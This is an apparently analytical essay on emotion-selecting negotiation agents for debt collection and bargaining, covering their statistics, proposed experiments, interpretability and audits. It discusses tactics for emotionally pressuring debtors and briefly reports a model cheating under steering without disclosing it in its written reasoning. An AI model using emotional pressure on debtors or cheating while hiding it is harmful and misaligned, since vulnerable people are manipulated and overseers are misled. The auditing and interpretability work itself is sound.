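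Order mattered as well. Sinaceur told INSEAD Knowledge, in *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating*, that alternation worked better when it began with happiness than with anger. According to Rice Business' *Crazy Like A Fox*, negotiators who closed on a negative note also did better than those who closed on a positive one. Variety alone would not produce these differences. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* points out that it is uncertain how far the advice extends to displays chosen for effect.

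### Natural sequences and effective ones

The move from happy to angry shows how far the two kinds of research can diverge. It has the best human evidence of any emotional change tested in these studies, but EmoDebt's prior gives it a probability of 0.05, the minimum in the matrix. That is reasonable as psychology, because contented people rarely become angry from one moment to the next, but it is an unhelpful place to start looking for tactics. An agent following the prior would open with neutral, happy, angry in 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%, of negotiations. It would open with neutral, angry, happy twice as often, although Sinaceur found that order weaker.

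The search therefore had little chance to try the tactic. If all 200 of its negotiations followed the prior and lasted seven turns, the agent would move from happy to angry only about eight times in total. So even if none of the learned matrices favoured that move, this would be poor evidence that the tactic fails against language models.

Long and colleagues write that EmoDebt does not simply mimic human emotional patterns but "discovers novel, effective emotional strategies", and their conclusion calls the transitions it finds "psychologically-plausible". Departing from the prior shows only that the agent doesn't change emotions the way people naturally do. A human negotiator who deliberately turned from friendly to angry would depart from it too. Showing that a strategy is novel would require comparing it with the tactics people use on each other, which Long and colleagues do not do.

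### Evidence from real debtors

Students bargaining over phones differ greatly from people who have fallen behind on a loan. Liao, Du and colleagues (2021) studied a closer setting in *Carrots or sticks in debt collection services?*, using speech recognition, text analysis and measures of vocal emotion to analyse 3,204 randomly sampled calls from a large consumer finance company in East Asia. According to Long and colleagues' summary, strategies that evoked happiness or fear shortened repayment time, while those that reduced happiness or provoked anger delayed repayment.

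These are emotions evoked in the debtor, whereas EmoDebt's labels describe the collector. A calm collector can frighten a debtor by mentioning a court date, and an angry one can provoke either fear or anger. We therefore can't infer which label to put in a prompt from the finding that fear speeds repayment. The data also come from ordinary calls, in which collectors may have chosen a harsher approach for borrowers who were already unlikely to pay.

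Some things that matter in phone calls have no counterpart in text. In *How to say?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that borrowers stayed delinquent longer when collectors spoke faster, more quietly and at a higher pitch.

Automated persuasion may work less well on people than on language models. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a regression discontinuity and a randomized experiment to compare AI and human callers who contacted real delinquent borrowers. The AI was substantially less effective. Replacing it with human callers six days into the delinquency closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 1% less of the initial late payment than those called only by people. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Newer systems may do better, and the study did not isolate the effect of emotion,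 but its results are a reason to doubt that a 99.7% agreement rate between two copies of GPT-4o-mini would carry over to human debtors.

### Random emotions in EmoDistill

If unpredictability wins concessions, a policy might do well by changing emotions often, whichever ones it picks. *EmoDistill* tests this directly with an agent that drew each emotion at random from the full list of 28. The table gives average utility, the share of the bargaining gap closed in the agent's favour, over 20 cases per task. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the agent's messages in all three versions.

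| Task | Untreated | Random emotions | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5.0 | 40.6 | 63.6 |
| Disaster | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Hospital | 35.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Bedtime | 45.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 |

In the debt task, random emotions produced a gain of 35.6 points, 61% of the selector's 58.6-point gain. They also raised the agreement rate from 50% to 85%, while the selector raised it to 95%. Individual results had standard deviations of about 40 points for both random emotions and the selector. If the groups are treated as independent, the gain from random emotions is 3.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The selector's further gain of 23 points has a 95% interval from about −2 to 48. The evidence that random emotions help in this task is therefore stronger than the evidence that choosing them well helps further.

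In the other three tasks, random emotions scored 2 to 5 points below the untreated model. These differences are well within the uncertainty, which with 20 cases is roughly 17 to 30 points in either direction. But these tasks give no evidence that variety helps in general. The debt task may be an exception because the untreated collector was so weak that almost any disturbance to its usual behaviour could have helped. It failed to reach agreement in half the cases, and when it succeeded it closed only 10% of the gap.

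The random agent differed from the untreated one in having emotions at all, as well as in their variety, so a single well-chosen emotion might have done just as well. When Long and colleagues tested one emotion at a time on the debt cases, several scored significantly higher than the neutral prompt on the judge's ratings. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because they had lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00185 to allow for 27 comparisons. It is also unclear whether the untreated agent was instructed to be neutral. The main text describes it as having no emotion selector, but a table in the appendix labels it "neutral". If it was given that instruction, some of the gain from random emotions may come from dropping it.

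A second comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model as the collector and DeepSeek-V3 as the debtor. Random emotions raised the agreement rate from 50% to 95%, a difference that would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But the agreements were worse for the collector, closing 34.5% of the gap on average instead of 55.6%, so utility rose only from 27.8 to 32.8. The learned selector scored 19.4, below both. It trailed random emotions by about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive at most. Still, a selector that had learned generally effective tactics should have beaten random choice by a clear margin.

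### Temperature in EvoEmo

*EvoEmo*'s temperature experiment offers a graded version of the test, with more random transitions at higher temperatures.

| Temperature | Buyer's savings | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 41.5% | 10.3 |

Savings more than doubled as the transitions became more random. Greater variety may explain this, but temperature also changes which emotions appear. The usual method raises each transition probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales each row to sum to 1. With this method, a temperature of 0.1 would raise the chance of staying neutral in EmoDebt's prior from 20% to about 81%. A buyer at that temperature mostly repeats one emotion, so its low savings could come from a poor choice of emotion as easily as from a lack of variety.

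Long and colleagues apply the temperature to the choice of emotion in their algorithm, but elsewhere they say it controls the randomness of the language model's responses. If it did both, the more successful buyers may have varied their arguments and offers as well as their emotions.

The table from Long and colleagues has no measures of spread, and a comparison with another of their experiments suggests the results are noisy. They state that they fixed the temperature at 0.9 and ran five iterations in all experiments. In their test of the number of iterations, five produced savings of 41.7% in 6.0 rounds. If those settings applied in that test, raising the temperature from 0.9 to 1.0 left savings unchanged but added more than four rounds. A change that small should hardly matter, so the 10.3 rounds at a temperature of 1.0 may be partly due to chance.

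*EvoEmo*'s other baseline suggests that variety is not a complete explanation. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted throughout often saved more than buyers with no emotion label. Evolved policies did better still, but they differed from the fixed ones in both variety and choice of emotions.

### Random exploration in EmoDebt

EmoDebt provides the clearest evidence that variety alone isn't enough to improve results. Its frozen prior is already close to random, with an average row entropy near the maximum, yet a collector using this matrix reached fewer agreements, on slower terms, than one with no emotion labels. The most predictable of the four learned matrices, with an entropy of 0.482, produced the fastest repayment of any pairing.

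The random-exploration run is harder to explain. It cut the average collection time from the prior's 10.2 times the target to 3.6, while agreements fell from 83.4% to 72.8%. The average includes only negotiations that ended in agreement, so losing difficult cases would lower it. But to explain the whole drop in collection time, the lost 10.6% of cases would have needed repayment periods averaging about 55 times the target. Extra variety cannot explain the drop either, because the prior is already almost as varied as possible.

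The procedure may explain why the random version's results differ from the frozen prior's, but Long and colleagues say only that this version explores emotional transitions randomly without guidance. If it drew a new label on every turn, the difference is puzzling, because the two versions would be similar. If it generated many random matrices and kept the best, it was a crude search, and its faster repayment shows that selection helps. The published code should show which procedure they used.

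### Three explanations

The learned policies may have rediscovered human tactics. In *EvoEmo*, negative emotions sometimes secured better prices but made agreement less likely. This fits the human research well, as van Kleef found that anger wins concessions and Yip and Schweinsberg found that it drives people away. A language model could treat anger as a sign that someone won't concede further without having any feelings itself, since human writing contains many angry people who refuse to move.

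The match is much weaker for EmoDebt's particular transitions. Its best-supported pattern, the move from neutral to sad, has been interpreted in print as an appeal for sympathy, but none of the negotiation experiments described above tested sadness. The closest emotion they tested was disappointment, which alternated with anger in Sinaceur and colleagues' third experiment. EmoDebt's move from angry to neutral, which has a probability of 0.782, conflicts with the finding that negotiators do better when they become angry late and end with a negative emotion.

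The policies may instead exploit quirks of language models that people don't share. The three seller models in *EvoEmo* conceded to different emotions, which suggests this. All three learned from vast amounts of human writing, so a tactic that worked through common human psychology should work on all of them. EmoDistill's selector learned from Qwen3.5-Plus negotiating with itself and did worse than random choice against DeepSeek-V3, though a different model also wrote its messages in that test.

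On the other hand, the full EmoDistill system scored 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, close to the 72.2 it scored against Qwen3.5-Plus, the debtor model it trained with, so what it learned is not peculiar to that model. These scores don't show whether people would respond the same way. Long and colleagues suggest that training language models to be helpful and polite makes them too accommodating in negotiations. Such a weakness would appear in models from many companies, and researchers could mistake it for human psychology until they tested the policy on people.

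Varying the emotion could help as a form of search, without any psychology. Suppose that two of the seven emotions would persuade a given debtor, but the collector doesn't know which. A collector that picks one emotion at random and keeps it succeeds 2 times in 7, or 29% of the time. One that picks again at random on each of six turns has a 1 − (5/7)⁶, or 87%, chance of finding a persuasive emotion. This would explain why random emotions produced so many more agreements in EmoDistill's debt task, and why a policy that had learned the right emotion could do better with less variety.

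A comparison in *EmoDistill* suggests that the choice of emotion may matter less than the selector's results on debt imply. Long and colleagues compared the emotions of 2,104 recorded debt messages, which were assigned at random, with those the selector preferred for the same situations. The two matched in 6.5% of all messages but only 4.8% of the highest-rated quarter. If the preferred emotions led to much better messages, matches should have been more common in that quarter. However, the selector learned from negotiation outcomes, not from these ratings, and good outcomes and high ratings may depend on different things.

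Variation probably accounts for much of the gain in EmoDistill's debt task, where the starting point was very poor, but it cannot explain EmoDebt's results. The main remaining explanations for those are human tactics and quirks of language models. The differences between sellers make quirks somewhat more likely, but the seller results come from a different task, and none of the five systems has negotiated with people.

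### An experiment to separate them

A researcher could distinguish between the three explanations by changing which emotions the collector shows while preserving how they vary. The researcher would take a learned matrix, leave "neutral" in place because every negotiation starts there, and shuffle the other six labels. Where the original collector would turn sad, for example, the relabelled collector might turn happy. Each row would keep its entropy, and the emotion would change as often as before. Six labels can be ordered in 720 ways, so the researcher could draw a new order for each negotiation. The collector's offers would follow a fixed script, as in van Kleef's experiment, because an emotion label can otherwise change the offer as well as the tone.

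Both versions would then be tested against the language model used in training, several unfamiliar models, and people. The table shows how the original matrix should perform compared with the relabelled one.

| Opponent | If it uses human tactics | If it exploits model quirks | If it mostly adds variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in training | Better | Better | Same |
| Unfamiliar models | Better | Better only if they share the quirk | Same |
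| People | Better | Same | Same |

Two more collectors would complete the design, one with no emotion labels and one that keeps the best single emotion throughout. If variation itself helps, even the relabelled matrix should outperform the single emotion.

The human participants could be paid volunteers with invented debts and a real bonus for good terms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the agreement rate from 70% to 80%, the researcher would need about 290 negotiations with each version. Van Kleef's experiment had about 40 participants per group, and EmoDistill's comparisons had 20 cases. With language models on both sides, 290 negotiations cost little, so anyone with EmoDebt's code and the full learned matrices could run the tests in the first two rows of the table.

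## Methods that recover part of how a policy works

Researchers can find out which parts of an emotional policy matter, without first explaining why they work, by resetting parts of it and measuring the change in performance. Long and colleagues ran a crude version of this test on EmoDebt when they froze the prior matrix, which amounts to resetting all seven learned rows at once. Performance dropped sharply, so something in the learned matrix matters. Resetting the rows one at a time would show which ones do.

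### Replacing one row at a time

In a row replacement test, the experimenter swaps one learned row for the prior's row, or for one with seven equal probabilities, and repeats the same negotiations. The test measures how much the agreement rate and the repayment period change.

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, applied the same idea to agents that play video games and navigate grids. They chose a default action, such as repeating the previous one, and made the agent take it in randomly selected situations. For each situation, they counted how often the agent succeeded and failed with its own choice and with the default. They ranked the situations with formulas that software engineers use to locate faulty lines in a program. Simplified agents that kept their own choices only in the top-ranked situations performed about as well as the originals, often while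 taking the default in 90% of situations. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) reports similar performance with a ranking based on causal effects.

Ranking situations by how often the agent visited them worked poorly. In CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the pole is usually near the centre, but the important decisions come when it is about to fall. A rarely used row of an emotional policy could be important for the same reason, but its effect is limited. Replacing a row can change a negotiation only if the agent uses it, so a row with 0.04 expected visits can't change the agreement rate by more than 4 percentage points.

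The best neutral row to test is the one with the 0.964 entry, from the GPT-4o-mini collector that faced GPT-5-mini. The experimenter would run each debt case once with the learned row and once with the prior's row, using the same models and prompts. Both runs can share random numbers, arranged so that the two rows produce the same emotion as often as possible. The second message's emotion would still differ between the two runs in 81% of cases, because the rows overlap by only 0.15 for "sad" and 0.036 for all other emotions combined.

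This collector originally reached agreement in 95.9% of cases. With about 290 negotiations per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 90%. Language models can word their messages differently each time, so the experimenter should also run the unchanged matrix twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

A drop could occur even if sadness is not a good opening. The prior's neutral row leads to happy, surprising, angry, disgust or fear 65% of the time, compared with at most 3.6% for the learned row, and the search had little chance to tune the rows for those emotions. The collector might do worse because it ends up in badly tuned rows. To check, the experimenter could keep the learned neutral row, reset the other six to the prior, and compare this version with the frozen prior. The two differ only in the neutral row. If the version with the learned row performs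 as well as the full learned matrix, most of what the search found is to open neutrally and then turn sad.

The disgust row needs a different design because the agent rarely uses it. If the agent again enters disgust 0.04 times per negotiation under the matrix in which disgust leads to surprise or happiness 97% of the time, a thousand negotiations would produce about 40 conversations that reach disgust. The experimenter could save each one at that point and continue it eight times with the learned row and eight times with the prior's, for 320 continuations of each kind. These would provide less information than 320 separate negotiations because continuations of the same conversation resemble each other. Multiplying the average difference in agreement rate between the two kinds by 0.04 gives the row's approximate effect on the overall agreement rate. A 10-point difference per visit would change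 the overall rate by about 0.4 points.

### Repeating the search

A row that matters may still be only one of several that would work equally well. Repeating the search with different random seeds would show which patterns recur. The searches should start from a matrix with all entries equal, so that a shared pattern can't come from the prior.

To separate recurring patterns from chance, an analyst could run 20 searches and keep only the patterns that appear in at least nine. If drift alone determined the largest entry in each row, each emotion would have the largest entry in a given row in about three of the 20 searches. The probability that any emotion would lead any of the seven rows in nine or more searches would be below 5%. Each search takes up to 200 negotiations, so all 20 would take at most 4,000.

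Comparing matrices entry by entry gives too much weight to rows that the agent rarely uses. Gross and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing the complete behaviour of their policies, which they could calculate because they had an exact model of the environment. No such model exists for two language models negotiating, but the matrix alone determines the probability of every opening sequence of emotions, such as neutral followed by sad twice. An analyst can compare those probabilities across searches.

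If a pattern recurs, the reward probably favours it against that debtor model, but a useful pattern may not recur. If opening with sadness and opening with anger worked equally well, the searches would split between them and neither might appear in nine. Gross and colleagues also found that combining several equivalent policies can make an agent more robust when its environment changes, so the extra searches might improve the collector too.

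### Sensitivity analysis of the Gaussian process

EmoDebt's search records contain too little information to support an analysis of which matrix entries matter most. The search fits a Gaussian process that predicts a reward for any matrix, so an analyst could change one entry at a time and see which changes move the prediction most, without running new negotiations. But the records cover at most 200 matrices, with one reward each.

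A simpler model shows the scale of the problem. Suppose each of the 42 free entries has a straight-line effect on the chance of agreement. The standard error for the effect of changing one entry by 0.1 is then roughly

0.1 × 0.46 / (0.1 × √157) = 0.037

Here 0.46 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 70% success rate, 0.1 is the typical spread of an entry across the candidates, and 157 is the 200 negotiations minus the model's 43 coefficients. The error is 3.7 percentage points. As calculated earlier, even a very effective transition in a heavily used row would change the agreement rate by only 2.8 points, and one in the disgust row by 0.08. The entries spread out further as the search moves, which would reduce the error somewhat, but not nearly enough to detect an effect in the disgust row.

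The Gaussian process also gives a difference in a rarely used row as much weight as one in a heavily used row. Giving each entry its own length scale would let the process discount irrelevant entries, but the analyst would have to estimate 49 length scales from the same 200 results. Sensitivity analysis could suggest which rows to replace first. The replacement test is much more powerful because it changes an entry by as much as 0.8 and can use as many negotiations as the experimenter can run.

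### Pruning a policy to a few rules

An analyst who knows which parts of a policy matter can remove the rest. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, tested this on standard control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. They recorded the choices of a trained neural network and fitted a decision tree with up to 1,024 leaves to those choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each leaf is an action at the end of one path.

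Their best pruning method counts how often the agent visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the cut only if the average reward is at least

min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), R_base − Δ)

where R_base is the original tree's reward, R_prev is the reward before this cut, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest acceptable reward. If a batch fails, the method splits it in half and tries each half separately. This protects nodes that the agent rarely visits but needs, which Ringer and Tokic found to be a real problem.

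Losses can accumulate under this rule. With an original reward of 100, a Δ of 5 and a Φ of 80, the first cut must leave a reward of at least 95. If it leaves exactly 95, the next cut has to leave only 90, and the final tree may have lost a fifth of the original reward. Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test, but their formula compares averages without accounting for chance variation.

On one landing task, the full tree earned an average of 236.5. The average fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves but rose back to 206.4 at 32. Removing the extra branches may have helped, but individual results had standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165, so some of the recovery could be chance. In CartPole, the method cut the tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. On most tasks, performance held up at first as leaves were removed, then fell sharply. Ringer and Tokic measured readability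 only by the number of leaves, and they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

In EmoDebt, a simplification could replace a whole row of the matrix with that row's most likely emotion. The analyst should compare each simplified version with the original matrix, so that small losses don't add up, and accept it only if the data rule out a drop in the agreement rate of more than, for example, five percentage points. An 80% chance of accepting a harmless simplification requires about 195 negotiations per version when the agreement rate is 95.9%, and about 980 when it is 72.7%. The result might be a rule such as "open neutrally, turn sad, and return to neutral after anger". If some of the policy's success comes from unpredictability, fixed rules will perform worse and fail the test.

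### Extracting trees and state machines

EmoDebt's matrix is already a small state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, so it needs no extraction. Extraction is more useful for a policy like EmoDistill's selector, which scores 28 emotions in every situation. Saulières lists 34 works that build a readable copy of an opaque policy. Seventeen use decision trees and nine use graphs, a category that includes state machines.

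A copy trained only on the original agent's own runs tends to fail once it makes a mistake, because it then reaches situations that its training data didn't cover. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses a standard remedy called DAgger. The copy, a decision tree, acts for a while, and the program looks up what the original agent would have done in the situations the tree reached. It then refits the tree with these examples included. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, also weights the examples so that the tree learns most from situations where a wrong choice would do the most harm. For networks with a memory, Koul and colleagues showed in 2019 how to compress the memory into a limited number of states and extract the transitions between them.

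Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines this as the percentage of situations in which the copy and the original choose the same action. If the policy chooses at random, even an accurate copy can score low. A perfect copy of EmoDebt's prior matrix would agree with the original only 15% of the time when both draw an emotion after a neutral message. Comparing the two sets of probabilities would avoid this problem.

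A copy can also have high fidelity and still be wrong in rare situations. If the collector draws 2.9 emotions per negotiation and uses the disgust row 0.04 times, a copy with a completely wrong disgust row loses at most 1.4 percentage points of fidelity. A high score therefore shows only that the copy is right in common situations, and the agent's most harmful messages may come from an uncommon one.

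Good performance also doesn't show that a copy is faithful. In one of Ringer and Tokic's landing tasks, the neural network scored 149 and the tree copied from it scored 233. The tree must have behaved differently to score higher, so studying it would have taught someone about the tree rather than the network.

### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

The SILVER paper and *ReShap* (2026) both report user studies in which people saw a situation from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and worked out what the tree would do. The first study had 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning, and the second had 50. Each participant completed only four trials. This tests whether people can follow a tree that is in front of them. How well they could predict the original agent also depends on how often the tree matches it. If readers follow the tree correctly 90%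 of the time and it matches the agent 80% of the time, they will be right about the agent in roughly 72% of cases, not counting misreadings that happen to match the agent's action.

Two studies from 2025 asked people to predict what the agent itself would do. In one, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants answered more questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with a baseline method. The paper attributes this to its explanations showing which events are certain and which are only possible. An explanation of EmoDebt would need to make the same distinction, since EmoDebt's next emotion is usually uncertain.

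The other study is the next-action test from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* described earlier, in which 29 participants predicted the moves of a simulated rescue robot. A language model wrote the paper's explanations in prose, using the relevant path through an extracted decision tree. Listing the same path's rules in a fixed template helped participants much less. Accurate rules may therefore be of little use to a reader until someone explains what they mean as a whole.

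Participants could not reliably spot invented facts in the prose explanations. They liked these explanations no better than ones based on samples of the robot's past actions, although the prose led to much better predictions. In interviews, some participants said an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another robot.

### Explaining a single message

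Someone who disputes one message needs an explanation of that message rather than of the whole policy. For EmoDebt, a log can provide one if it records the current emotion, the matrix in use, the random number, the resulting label, the full prompt and the message. Suppose the collector is neutral, the prior matrix is in use and the random number is 0.52. Adding the probabilities in the neutral row from left to right gives "happy" the range from 0 to 0.15, "surprising" 0.15 to 0.30, "angry" 0.30 to 0.45 and "sad" 0.45 to 0.60. Since 0.52 falls in the range for "sad", that becomes the label. This fully explains the choice of label, and anyone with the log can check it.

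The log is less useful for explaining the message, because the language model decides how to express the label. In EmoMAS's disaster-rescue task, with survivors who applied pressure, Long and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each message followed the selected emotion. It judged that 85.8% to 95.6% of messages did, depending on the negotiating model and the method of choosing emotions. A log should therefore store the message as well as the label.

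EmoDebt's language model doesn't choose the emotion label, so if it is asked why it is sad, a reason it draws from the conversation can't be the true one. Such a reason might still explain the wording, which the model did produce in response to the debtor.

The rescue-robot experiments show how such errors arise. Researchers gave GPT-4 situations in which a robot's move was consistent with either exploring rooms or clearing rubble to reach victims. When the robot was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy 90% of the time if given the path from the decision tree. With only samples of the robot's past behaviour, or none at all, it was never right, because it defaulted to the strategy expected of a rescue robot. A model explaining a debt collector could easily default to the expected motive in the same way. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can also be incomplete, as when Claude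 cheated under "desperate" steering without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

### Negotiators built to be readable

In *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by making written reasoning part of the decision. Their agent, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, negotiates job offers and the division of camping supplies. It produces each reply in eight steps. First it names the user's emotion, the trigger and the user's view of the situation. It then suggests a different perspective and a more constructive belief. Finally, it picks one of 12 strategies, justifies the choice and writes the reply.

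In one example, a candidate who asked for a salary of 90,000 objects to an offer of 60,000. The agent identifies concern and mild disappointment, attributes them to the gap between the two figures, and chooses "positive framing", which means stressing possible gains. It then offers bonuses linked to promotion. A reader can see which emotions the agent inferred and object if it was wrong, which EmoDebt's matrix does not allow.

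The training method doesn't check whether the reasons are accurate. For each conversation, the program generates five chains of reasoning and compares the reply that follows each one with a reference reply written by ChatGPT. It treats a chain as a good example if the similarity is above 0.8 (the maximum is 1) and as a bad one if it is below 0.4. A mistaken account of the user's feelings therefore counts as good reasoning whenever the reply that follows it is similar enough to ChatGPT's.

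Kajare and colleagues also trained versions with some of the steps removed. In the job interviews, a score from 0 to 1 for how well replies fitted the intended strategy fell from 0.823 to 0.741 when they removed the strategy and its justification. It fell to 0.702 when they removed only the five steps about the user's emotion and outlook. The steps evidently improve replies on average, but this doesn't show that the reasons given for a particular reply produced it. The link from strategy to reply is the most credible, because the design passes the chosen strategy on to the reply. An experimenter could test the other links by changing the stated trigger while keeping the conversation the same, and seeing whether the strategy changes.

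Kajare and colleagues write in their abstract that PRISMA "substantially enhances the interpretability" of negotiation, but their evidence is indirect. Three annotators rated whether the reasoning in the training dialogues was well formed, complete and useful. The reasoning scored 4.27 and 4.22 out of 5 for the two tasks, after dialogues that scored below 3 on any measure were removed. Evaluators rated the finished agent's fluency, bargaining, fairness and other qualities, but not its interpretability. Kajare and colleagues call for controlled user studies.

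EmoMAS takes a different approach and divides the choice of emotion among three advisers. The orchestrator can select only an emotion that at least one of them recommended, a restriction that Long and colleagues say ensures interpretability. With a log of the confidences and weights, an analyst can work out whose advice was decisive. Suppose the payoff table, the Q-learning table and the language-model judge have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

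| Adviser | Weight | Confidence in "neutral" | Confidence in "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Q-learning table | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The agent chooses "neutral". Without the payoff table, the totals would be 0.12 for "neutral" and 0.33 for "sad", so the payoff table decided the outcome. How much more can be explained depends on the adviser. Anyone can look up an entry in the payoff table, but a Q-learning value may be left over from random initialization, and the judge's written rationale has the same weakness as any other stated reason. Long and colleagues fairly describe the system as "only partially interpretable".

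### The case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones, and disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. When many models perform about equally well, some of them are probably simple. The existence of equally good policies makes a single learned matrix hard to interpret, but it also lets a designer choose the most readable policy.

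The usual reply is that simpler policies can perform worse. Ringer and Tokic's initial trees earned only 56% of the neural network's reward on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2D, two simulated running and walking tasks, though the trees roughly matched the networks on most of the other tasks. These initial trees could have up to 1,024 leaves, so they were also hard to read. They were copies of a network, and a simple policy trained directly on the task might have done better.

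For emotional policies, the results depend on the task. In debt collection with GPT-4o-mini, EmoMAS's hand-set payoff table did almost as well on its own as all three advisers together, with outcome scores of 14.7 and 14.8. In surgery scheduling, using the table alone led to far fewer agreements than using the full system, but a model with no emotional policy reached slightly more than the full system.

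## What an audit can establish without a psychological explanation

An auditor can calculate how often EmoDebt selects the angry label without knowing how anger affects a debtor. Suppose a creditor wants to know the chance of at least one angry label in a negotiation with six messages from the collector. The opening message is always neutral, so the other five messages require five draws, starting from neutral.

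Let a(i, k) be the chance of at least one angry label in the next k draws when the current emotion is i. With a(i, 0) = 0,

a(i, k) = P(angry | i) + Σ P(j | i) × a(j, k − 1)

where the sum runs over the six emotions other than anger. The first term is the chance of anger on the next draw. The sum covers every way of drawing something else first and turning angry later. For two draws from neutral under the prior matrix, with the other six emotions in column order, this gives

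0.15 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.255

The chance of at least one angry label rises to 34.5% after three draws, 42.4% after four and 49.3% after five. About half of six-message negotiations would therefore contain an angry label, even though the prior makes anger the most likely next emotion only after anger or disgust.

### Rules that limit anger

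An auditor can use the same arithmetic to work out what a restriction would do before running any negotiations. In the table, any probability that a restriction removes from anger goes to neutral.

| Rule added to the prior matrix | At least one angry label in five draws | Two angry labels in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 11.5% |
| No direct move from neutral to angry | 28.3% | 5.6% |
| No entry for moving to angry above 0.05 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
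| Always neutral after an angry message | 49.3% | 0% |
| Always neutral after any emotional message | 39.9% | 0% |

Forcing the collector back to neutral after an angry message does not prevent the first one. Blocking the direct change from neutral to anger still lets the collector reach anger through other emotions. The best rule depends on whether the creditor objects to any anger or only to sustained anger.

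The cap also limits the chance of anger over several draws. If no entry for moving to anger exceeds c, the chance of any anger in k draws is at most 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, whatever the other entries are. Keeping that chance below 10% over five draws requires a cap of about 0.021. But over the 29 draws of the longest possible negotiation, a cap of 0.05 still allows a 77% chance of anger, compared with about 98% under the unrestricted prior.

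### Model checking

For seven emotions, a spreadsheet is enough. For larger systems there are probabilistic model checkers, which Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, introduce with a children's board game of about 22,500 states. The user describes the system in a modelling language such as PRISM and states a requirement in a formal logic. The checker, in their case Storm, then builds the table of transitions and solves the equations. It can return either a yes or no or the probability itself, up to a small numerical error. The requirement for anger could be

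P≤0.10 (F≤5 angry)

which means that the probability of reaching "angry" within five steps must be at most 0.10. The prior fails it.

Some requirements depend on the past, such as "no more than one angry message per negotiation". A seven-state table can't express this, but combining each state with a count of angry messages so far (none, one, or more than one) gives 21 states, which can. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same approach for language-model agents in general, with states that can include an agent's memory and the tools it has used.

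Researchers have checked learned policies this way. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used COOL-MC, a tool built on Storm, to study a neural network that chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated sepsis patients. The patient model had 717 states and came from about 17,000 hospital records. In this model, 87.51% of patients would survive under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst. The trained network also reached 87.51%.

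The network had a perfect score, but in 93.4% of states it relied most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, rather than on anything about the patient's condition. Gross suspects it had learned to continue or adjust the last dose and might fail on patients unlike those in the model. EmoDebt has a similar dependence by design, since its next emotion depends only on its last.

*COOL-MC* (2026), a study named after the tool, applies these checks to a policy for maintaining a network of bridges. It also replaces some of the policy's actions with others, much as a row replacement test replaces rows of a matrix.

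The sepsis study could calculate survival because it had a model of how patients respond to treatment, but nobody has such a model for debtors. Model checking can therefore calculate the exact probability of an angry label, but not the probability that a debtor repays, breaks off or comes to harm.

It also can't establish much about the collector's words, because a cap on the label "angry" does not stop a language model from writing a threat under the label "neutral". In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) tried to check generated text directly by treating every possible string of tokens as a state. To keep this manageable, they followed only the most likely tokens at each step and stopped at a fixed length. For Gemma, the three most likely tokens covered 90% of the probability on average. If they covered exactly 90% at every step,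 a check of a 40-token message would cover only 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, of the total probability, and would still have to follow 3⁴⁰ strings.

Policies that use a language model to choose the emotion are also harder to check. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its verification method works when a language model picks the actions, but that querying the model takes most of the running time. In EmoMAS, the adviser that judges psychological plausibility receives the last five emotions, along with the round, the debt and other details. With seven possible emotions, the last five alone can form 7⁵, or 16,807, different sequences.

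### Testing what the collector writes

An auditor has to run the collector and read its messages to find out what it writes. A matched test uses pairs of cases that differ in one detail, such as whether the debtor fell behind because of a supply problem or an illness. If the collector threatens the debtor more often in one case than in the other, the detail that differs is the likely cause.

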